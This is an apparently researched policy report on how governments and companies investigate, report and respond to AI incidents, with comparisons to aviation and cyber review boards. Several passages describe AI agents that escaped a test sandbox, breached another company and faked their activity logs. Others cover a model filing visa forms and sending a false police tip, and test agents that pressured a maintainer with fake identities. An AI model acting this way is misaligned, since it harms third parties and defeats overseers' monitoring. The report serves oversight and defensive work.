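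Keeping logs for 180 days would have covered the email thefts, which lasted about six weeks, but probably not the theft of the key. Microsoft suspects that the hackers took the key during an earlier break-in in 2021, two years before anyone was looking. For systems this sensitive, the Board recommended keeping access records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. The stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, so following that recommendation would have meant keeping records for about nine years.

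### A review board with no members

The Cyber Safety Review Board had modest powers. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. They were volunteers from government and industry, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*. The Board could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). It also could not choose its own cases. It completed three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the Microsoft intrusion.

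The Board's review of Microsoft took about seven months and drew on interviews with 20 organisations. Microsoft cooperated, and the Board's pressure seems to have mattered, because the company corrected its mistaken announcement only after the Board asked about it repeatedly. A less willing company could have refused to cooperate.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of several other advisory committees. Its memo cited "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The dismissals ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. Four Democratic senators asked for the Board's return in May. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted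 its structure reviewed first because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. His concern was reasonable, since the Board had members from the industry it investigated.

The Board's seats were still empty in late November 2026. That month Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. Officials linked none of the failures to hackers. Hanson found that the organisations were largely investigating themselves. The FAA, for instance, was working with the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspect sites. The Board might not have taken these cases even with its seats filled, since it never reviewed an accidental outage. Rosenzweig (2026) pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that CISA, which housed the Board, had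 also been without a permanent head since January 2025. Two bills in committee would create a successor covering both cyber and AI incidents, but both lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January.

### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is in better shape. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that software makers, security scanners and investigators can all use the same identifier for it. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the programme with funding from CISA.

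In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing catalogue would stay online but that it would add nothing after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Security teams all over the world relied on the catalogue, and updates were within a day of stopping when CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months. Matt Hartman, then acting head of cybersecurity at CISA, later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. That is hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement that CISA had "identified incremental funding" (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*).

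CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. According to unnamed sources cited in CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that Congress was considering a proposal to formalise the programme in August 2026, and that officials warned against rules that would make it hard to adapt.

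The number of new entries is now a bigger worry than funding. AI tools are finding flaws so fast that the catalogue gained over 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, and the French news site Clubic put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November. CISA published a plan that September to improve the entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) cites a specialist who said the plan ignored the main problem, the growing share of entries that do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form. For those entries, a company has to work out by hand whether it is exposed.

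Cloud companies do not always add flaws to the catalogue if they can fix them without any action by customers, and the Board wanted them to start. This gap probably matters for AI because most people use the leading models as a hosted service, so a developer could fix a fault in one without leaving a public record.

### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has most of what the cyber board lacked. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because federal regulators might have contributed to an accident, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*.

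When a serious accident happens, NTSB managers decide whether to send a "Go Team". The agency's specialists take turns on the duty roster and must be reachable 24 hours a day. Most keep their tools ready. A senior investigator leads the team, and each of the others takes one subject, such as the engines, the weather or what the crew did in the days before the flight.

Airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, so some evidence is already being recorded when an accident happens. Both recorders then go to a laboratory at the headquarters of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The laboratory processed 529 recording devices in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?*. Federal law also allows the agency to enter an accident site, inspect wreckage and company records, and issue subpoenas.

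Much of the expertise in an NTSB investigation comes from companies that may be at fault. The agency can make an airline, a manufacturer or a union a "party" to the investigation, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. Parties may send technical experts but not lawyers. The experts report to the NTSB and check the factual reports for accuracy. Parties may propose their own explanation of the accident, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. A major air crash can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The agency would struggle without them, since it has about 400 employees and investigates about 1,260 accidents a year according to one of its web pages, or 2,500 according to another.

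The team stays at the site for a few days to several weeks. After about a month the NTSB publishes a preliminary report. NTSB's *Media Resources* tells journalists that this report contains facts from the scene but no cause. Staff then reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a final report, and in major cases the board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order anyone to make them.

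The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, and people suing for damages cannot use its final report as evidence. This probably makes witnesses more candid, but the effect is limited because courts can still see much of the factual material.

Even in aviation, evidence gets lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and because nobody switched it off in time, it recorded over the accident. Within a month investigators determined that four bolts were missing from the panel. But Boeing could not find a record of who had removed the panel at its factory, and its security cameras had recorded over the old footage. Later that year Congress voted to require 25-hour voice recorders.

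The party system also depends on the parties' honesty. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on whether vapour in the fuel tank could ignite. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a relevant study of a military version of the plane.

### Stopping before the cause is known

A final report after a year or two comes too late for most emergency decisions, so aviation regulators act before it is finished. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, the FAA grounded the model within three days, before anyone had read the second plane's recorders. Satellite tracking data showed that both planes had climbed and dived in similar ways, and evidence from the crash site supported this. The FAA did not let the model fly again until the cause had been understood and fixed, which took another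 20 months.

Cyber responders can be as quick as those in transport, as the State Department showed. The two fields differ more in what investigators can rely on afterwards.

| | US airline accident | Intrusion at a US cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory recording | Flight data and voice recorders on every airliner | Logging rules for federal agencies; other customers have whatever the company keeps or sells |
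| Legal access | NTSB subpoenas and rights of entry | Police and the FBI can use court orders; the review board relied on cooperation |
| Permanent staff | About 400 people with an on-call roster | CISA and company response teams, but no members on the review board |
| Publication | Facts in about a month, a cause in one to two years | The company's own account, and three board reviews before 2025 |

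Mandatory recording probably matters most. The Commerce Department had legal rights to its own email, a supplier willing to help and government experts on call, but it still could not find out what had happened before 23 June. Subpoena power would not have helped, because the records did not exist.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Microsoft intrusion resembles an AI incident more closely than a plane crash does. After a crash, the NTSB can take custody of the wreckage and recorders. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer holds the evidence, decides how long to keep it and may be at fault. An AI company that took part in an investigation as Boeing does would supply most of the evidence as well as the expertise.

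Part of the aviation model applies well to AI, because a fault in a model exists in every copy, just as a design fault in one airliner may exist in every plane of that type. The division between accident and crime applies less well, because AI investigators will often not know at first which one they are dealing with. In aviation this usually becomes clear early, and the NTSB hands the case to the police or the FBI if it turns out to be criminal. Flight 800 was an exception, and the FBI spent 16 months on a parallel investigation before it concluded that there was no sign of a crime.

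The largest difference is that investigators can run an AI model again. CISA did something similar after the Microsoft intrusion by reproducing the hackers' method for extracting email. It didn't have the stolen key needed to forge login tokens, so it used ordinary ones. Later analysis of the hackers' tools confirmed that the reproduction was accurate apart from the forgery. CISA also learned from the reproduction that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log, so anyone with that log could detect a similar attack.

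With a model, investigators can change one instruction or remove one tool and see whether it still misbehaves. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, then:

*chance of seeing it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18% after 20 runs, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A team that doesn't see the behaviour in 20 runs has learned very little. The team also has to recreate the environment, including websites that may have changed and other agents that were acting at the time. Even a successful rerun shows only what the model tends to do, so investigators still need the original transcript to find out what it did during the incident and to whom.

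## Reporting an incident and activating a response

Recorders and on-call investigators are useful only if someone reports the incident. A plane crash is reported within minutes, but an AI incident may leave no sign outside one company's logs. A report therefore has to pass from a monitor, or an outsider who notices something odd, to the company, then to a government office, and then to people who can assess it. In 2026, several governments found that they lacked parts of this reporting chain.

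### From the first alarm to the assessors

The first alarm can come from monitoring software, an employee reading transcripts or someone outside the company. Outsiders need a contact address that is easy to find and checked at weekends, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise AI companies to set one up. Hugging Face stopped July's intrusion days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A victim's logs may show that an automated system broke in but not whose system it was. GovAI therefore wants regulators to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent.

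Whoever receives the alarm has to decide whether to escalate it, which is much easier with written criteria and an on-call manager who has the authority to stop a test. The three agencies recommend a control policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, with software that can carry out some of those responses automatically. Under such a policy, an agent contacting an unknown server might trigger a call to the security lead, while an agent copying model weights might trigger an immediate shutdown followed by a call.

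Escalation can also fail because the people who saw the alarm have reasons to keep quiet, such as a product launch that week. California's AI law offers them only weak whistleblower protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* explains that late amendments excluded most people who work for AI companies from that protection. The law covers reports about only four kinds of incident, and three of them apply only after someone has been hurt or killed.

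A report needs a recipient, a form and a deadline, and California has all three. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where both developers and the public can report incidents, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the form to ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Those answers are enough to open a file, but an assessor would also want to know which version of the model was involved, whether it is still running, who else is exposed and whether anyone has saved the transcripts. The office could add those questions without a new law.

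Next, someone has to sort the reports by urgency. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists this triage among the design choices California is making as it starts to apply its law. Triage requires a severity scale and people who can apply it. CNAS (2025), a US security think tank, warns that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A duty officer may therefore have to ask the company that filed a report how serious the incident is.

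The last step is to hand the case to assessors. Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but nothing in the law's reporting section requires anyone to investigate. According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either.

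### What the law requires

Four sets of rules apply, or soon will, to the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Law | In force | Report goes to | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours, to police or a public safety agency |
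| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 5 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |

In all three American states, "urgent" means an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

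- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

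According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A large developer that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

SB 53's first big test came within months, when OpenAI breached Hugging Face. At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the law's categories. KQED also pointed to an exemption for safety evaluations, but in the law's text it applies only to the fourth category and covers only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and its agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer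 could argue that the fourth category applied if the deception also showed a greater risk of catastrophe. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but its definition of an incident is almost the same. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation. Illinois has followed New York's timetable, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)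 adds that the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits do not start until 2028.

The EU covers more kinds of incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. They also promise to update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging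 Face incident, which California did not require it to report.

All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to suspect it, which makes them slow for emergency use. In the earlier invoice example, two hundred companies make their payments 72 hours after an agent first changes suppliers' bank details, and a well-prepared developer notices at hour 6. The case probably would not qualify for reporting. If it did, a report that met New York's deadline could arrive at hour 78, after the money had gone, and one that met California's could arrive on day 16. The ordinary deadlines suit learning and oversight. In an emergency, a government has to rely on the 24-hour clauses, which apply only when life is in danger, or on a company that chooses to report sooner.

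### The federal practices and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover much of what the state laws leave out, including near misses and harmless incidents during training and testing, but companies are not required to follow them.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do<br>2. Get staff and procedures ready |
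| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour<br>4. Check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit or stop what the agents are doing |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Inform the public |

Much of the first practice is ordinary computer security. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list and run it on machines they discard after one use. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these defences. They also want companies to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

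The second practice is for each company to write its own criteria and severity scores, run drills and work with outside auditors. If companies score severity on different scales, an official who receives reports from two of them on the same night could send the investigators to the less serious incident.

The White House has a separate process. In late September 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. It had no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October the task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting it assigned Emil Michael, the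 Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer.

Companies therefore had an order to report before anyone had designed the reporting process. Michael has threatened to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat gives the order some force, though export controls are poorly suited to punishing late reports.

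By mid-November the task force seemed to be trying to encourage companies to report incidents. It urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. The post relies on one unnamed official and says the reporting process is still being developed.

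The idea behind the offer is sound, because a candid report records what failed and when the company knew, which, as Hoefer points out, would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI also recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements for early reports, and aviation has had one since the 1970s. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives its penalty if the mistake was unintentional and reported within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The task force's version would protect AI companies less, because agencies can promise restraint only in their own enforcement, and private parties could still sue.

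There is no federal process for disclosing AI incidents to the public, so companies decide for themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's AI framework did not give companies a way to tell the public about incidents caused by models they had not yet released. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published one ten months later and disclosed six more incidents. The big developers have also agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the institute found it unclear how they use that agreement.

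### Services Australia and the visa forms

Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements on governments. The first involved OpenAI and Services Australia, which pays welfare and Medicare benefits. The prime minister's department examined the response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

The review found that OpenAI had notified Services Australia too late and in the wrong way, although the company had cooperated well since then. The government's own procedures also fell short, because they gave officials no means of recognising an incident that had no attacker. Officials had designed and tested the procedures for malicious cyber activity, and the review found that they worked well for that purpose.

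Nobody was sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so officials across government did not consider its wider implications early. The standard response to a hack is to fix the vulnerability, check what the intruder took and identify the intruder. Responders could complete all these steps without asking whether the developer had stopped the model's behaviour, or whether the model might be doing the same thing to another department. The review called for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who can bring in the rest of government.

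The review also recommended that Australia consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. Other recommendations would build contacts before the next incident, for example by seconding officials to AI companies. The review's criticism of the procedures is more believable because the government was assessing itself.

In the second incident, Anthropic's model filed twenty incomplete visa applications during testing, none of which were processed. The company reported them to the government, then disclosed them in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said the applications had prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first "action". They had more effect in Washington than the Hugging Face breach had on California's reporting office.

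Officials presumably reacted that way because a model under test had reached a live government system and months passed before the public heard about it. The size of the harm explains little of their reaction, and the incident would fall far short of SB 53's threshold.

Anthropic disclosed a worse delay at about the same time. According to Hoefer, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of it came before detection, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened it by a few days at most. Better monitoring, or an easy way for police to ask an AI company whether its model had sent a tip, might have shortened it by weeks.

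### What public databases can detect

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. Volunteers and editors have run the AI Incident Database since 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account, and editors group the accounts into numbered incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. Its software scans news articles, identifies those describing harm or possible harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event.

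Both are good for finding repeated incidents. If chatbots from three companies give the same dangerous medical advice in three countries, each regulator may miss the pattern, but a researcher searching either one can see it. They also let a triage officer compare a new case with earlier ones, which would have helped the Australians. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that countries' reports might eventually be comparable.

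Neither database can provide early warning of an incident that only the developer knows about. The visa applications could not have appeared in either before October. Mission Local describes another case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May and Reuters linked them to OpenAI in September. A search of public sources during those four months would have missed OpenAI's part in it. The counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean more incidents or just more journalists writing about AI. News stories rarely include a transcript, so a database entry can record what an agent did without helping anyone work out why.

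Official data will not fill the gap soon. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. Even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, so the state's first report could be nearly empty, which would not mean that no incidents had occurred.

### National emergency plans

An emergency plan specifies who takes charge and which powers and people become available once an event reaches a certain level. China's national plan, which its leadership revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks it covers. This gives ministries and provinces a reason to include AI in their own plans, which follow the national one.

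Chinese plans generally grade emergencies on four levels, with more senior officials taking charge at each. Deciding which AI events belong at which level is harder. China's internet regulator has already settled this for cyber incidents by publishing numerical thresholds, such as how many people's data leaked. Since November 2025 it has also required network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. An AI agent that breaks into a power company would trigger those rules whether or not anyone recognised it as an AI incident.

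Australia's crisis management framework assigns each hazard, such as a cyber incident, a lead minister and agency. The rapid review treats AI as changing the likelihood and severity of many hazards, and recommends that every lead agency reassess its plans. This avoids creating a new agency with no experience of floods or hospitals. It also carries a risk the review identified, that the first agency called will tend to interpret an incident as the kind it already knows.

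The American approach is closer to Australia's. The 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, calls for adding AI to the incident response doctrine that government and companies already use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for a narrower class of events, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and the results could be catastrophic. The visa forms would count as a control incident under the federal practices but hardly as a loss of control under RAND's definition. A country needs both thresholds, the lower one to determine who is notified and the higher one to determine whether the president must be alerted immediately.

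### When to tell other countries

The Services Australia incident crossed a border, and many others will too, because American and Chinese companies supply models to the whole world. In a statement from a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists called for international agreements on AI emergencies. They proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, "tripwires" that trigger action, and contingency plans, but they did not specify exactly where the tripwires should be.

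Public health already has a detailed procedure for reporting outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that detects an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to answer four questions about it. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread internationally? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. The organisation's head then consults experts on whether to declare an international emergency.

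Adapted for AI, this test might have worked well for the Services Australia incident. The damage was limited, but the event was unusual and OpenAI's models were running in many other countries. Those two yeses would have been enough for a notification, without anyone having to call the incident a catastrophe. A low threshold for notifying and a much higher one for declaring an emergency seems a sensible design for AI too.

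The health example also shows that a threshold does not guarantee a fast response. The World Health Organization knew about Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but declared an emergency only in August, after nearly a thousand people had died. The notification had worked, but officials hesitated to declare an emergency, partly because doing so could harm the affected countries.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a different trigger for use within one country. Before releasing an advanced model, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims, supported by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and would have the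 authority to obtain information about the cause.

Suppose a company claims that its agents cannot leave their test environment. One escape disproves the claim, so the company has to report it even if the agent did no damage. This rule would have triggered a report in the Hugging Face incident at the first breach of the sandbox, before any other company was harmed. But developers write the claims, and a company that claims less has less to report, so a regulator would have to review each company's claims for what they leave out.

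### Early triggers and false alarms

Lower thresholds produce more false alarms, which can quickly outnumber the real ones. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which ten are serious incidents. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one harmless run in a thousand. That still produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of alerts are real. A second check that keeps eight of the nine real cases and dismisses 99% of the false ones leaves 18 alerts, eight of them real. A small team can read 18 transcripts in a morning, but two of the ten incidents are missed.

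Whether to act on an alert depends on what the action costs:

*act if the chance that the alert is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent*

Suppose acting in time would prevent $10 million of harm. Pausing the one agent involved, which costs $5,000, makes sense if the chance that the alert is real is above 1 in 2,000. Shutting down the whole service, which costs $5 million, makes sense only if that chance is above 1 in 2. In the invented case, software should therefore pause the agent on every raw alert, even though over 99% are false. A full shutdown should wait for more evidence even after the second check, because only 44% of the alerts that pass it are real. A single threshold for "activating the response" would get one of these decisions wrong.

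Real companies do not know these figures, and the harm from a new kind of incident is especially hard to estimate. Even so, minor and reversible steps such as pausing one agent, saving its transcript or phoning an official can start early, while recalls, public accusations and declarations of national emergency need more evidence.

Poor assessment makes false alarms more disruptive. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that existing response frameworks do not deal adequately with AI's hidden decision-making. A team that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may shut down everything to be safe. After a few such shutdowns for false alarms, managers will be reluctant to approve the next one. Big Yellow Taxi, the alert that exposed the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, had raised false alarms before, but the State Department's analysts rightly investigated it.

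For reports to government, the evidence from 2026 favours lower thresholds. Australia was told too late and California had no right to be told, while no government has yet been flooded with trivial AI incident reports. Early reports can also be rough, since California lets developers amend theirs and the EU's code provides for updates. But including near misses, as GovAI proposes, would require staff to read the extra reports. The maintainers of the catalogue of software flaws are already struggling with a surge of AI-found entries, and an emergency office with a few people on duty would struggle with far fewer.

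## Testing a model quickly when something has gone wrong

An incident report describes what one copy of a model did on one occasion. Officials deciding whether to recall the model, or whom to warn, also need to know what the other copies could do, and testing the model is often the quickest way to find out. An emergency evaluation is a test with a deadline. It has to establish whether the model is capable of the dangerous behavior, how often the behavior occurs, how much help the model needs from people or special software, and whether the safeguards stop it.

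Different tests of the same model can give conflicting answers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the US government's testing centre within NIST, ran the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step with no malicious purpose stated. A team with time for only the first test would have reported that the safeguards worked.

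### What each step needs

| Step | Must exist beforehand | Can wait for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model | An access agreement with the developer | Downloading open weights |
| Run prepared tasks | Private test sets, secure computers, cleared staff | One or two new tasks modelled on the incident |
| Draw out its full ability | Test software and a large computing budget | Trying different prompts and settings |
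| Compare the result | Scores for people and earlier models on the same tasks | Running an extra model |
| State the error | An agreed statistical method | The calculation |

A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls, so testers need the developer's cooperation. They usually want a version with the external filters switched off, since a filter that blocks an answer hides whether the model could have given it. CAISI had such versions of three American models to compare with GLM-5.2. It also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains that these agreements are voluntary, so CAISI could spend the first week of a crisis negotiating with a company that has none. An agreement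 also needs to cover the exact version of the model involved in the incident, which the company may already have replaced.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. This is sensible because a model running with the wrong settings can look weaker than it is.

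The tasks probably take longest to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest as suitable for someone like a data analyst, while the hardest typically need ten years' experience in security. AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons also require some staff to have security clearance, because the questions and correct answers can be dangerous. Clearance usually takes weeks or months.

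An emergency team also needs somewhere safe to run a model that may already have attacked someone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine hacking test of seven models in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

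AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the test itself. It is now adding one, along with tighter controls on internet access. A team that built a test environment in a hurry would probably have less protection than AISI had.

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer recommended. Results also depend on how many tokens (fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word) the model may process. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. A failed attempt therefore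 shows only that the model could not do the task with that token budget and set-up. Testers under pressure can easily cut elicitation short, which makes a model look safer.

A result such as "reached step 17 of 32" means little until someone compares it with other results. For its comparisons, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and fits them so that:

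*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI (2026) scores models on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. It gave 800 points to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 999 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The method can also estimate a score from a sample of the tasks, which saves time in an emergency but widens the margin of error.

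### How many runs are enough

Rearranging the earlier formula for rerunning a model gives the number of runs, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a share *p* of runs:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $2.5 million |

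The costs are based on AISI's figure for one full-length cyber range run with Opus 4.6. A run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, and simpler tests cost far less. With enough computers, a team can do the runs at the same time, but someone still has to check the transcripts.

If testers don't see a behaviour in 299 runs, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. But if a company's agents complete a million runs a day, as in the earlier example about false alarms, the behaviour could still be happening nearly 10,000 times a day. In general, after *n* runs without the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.

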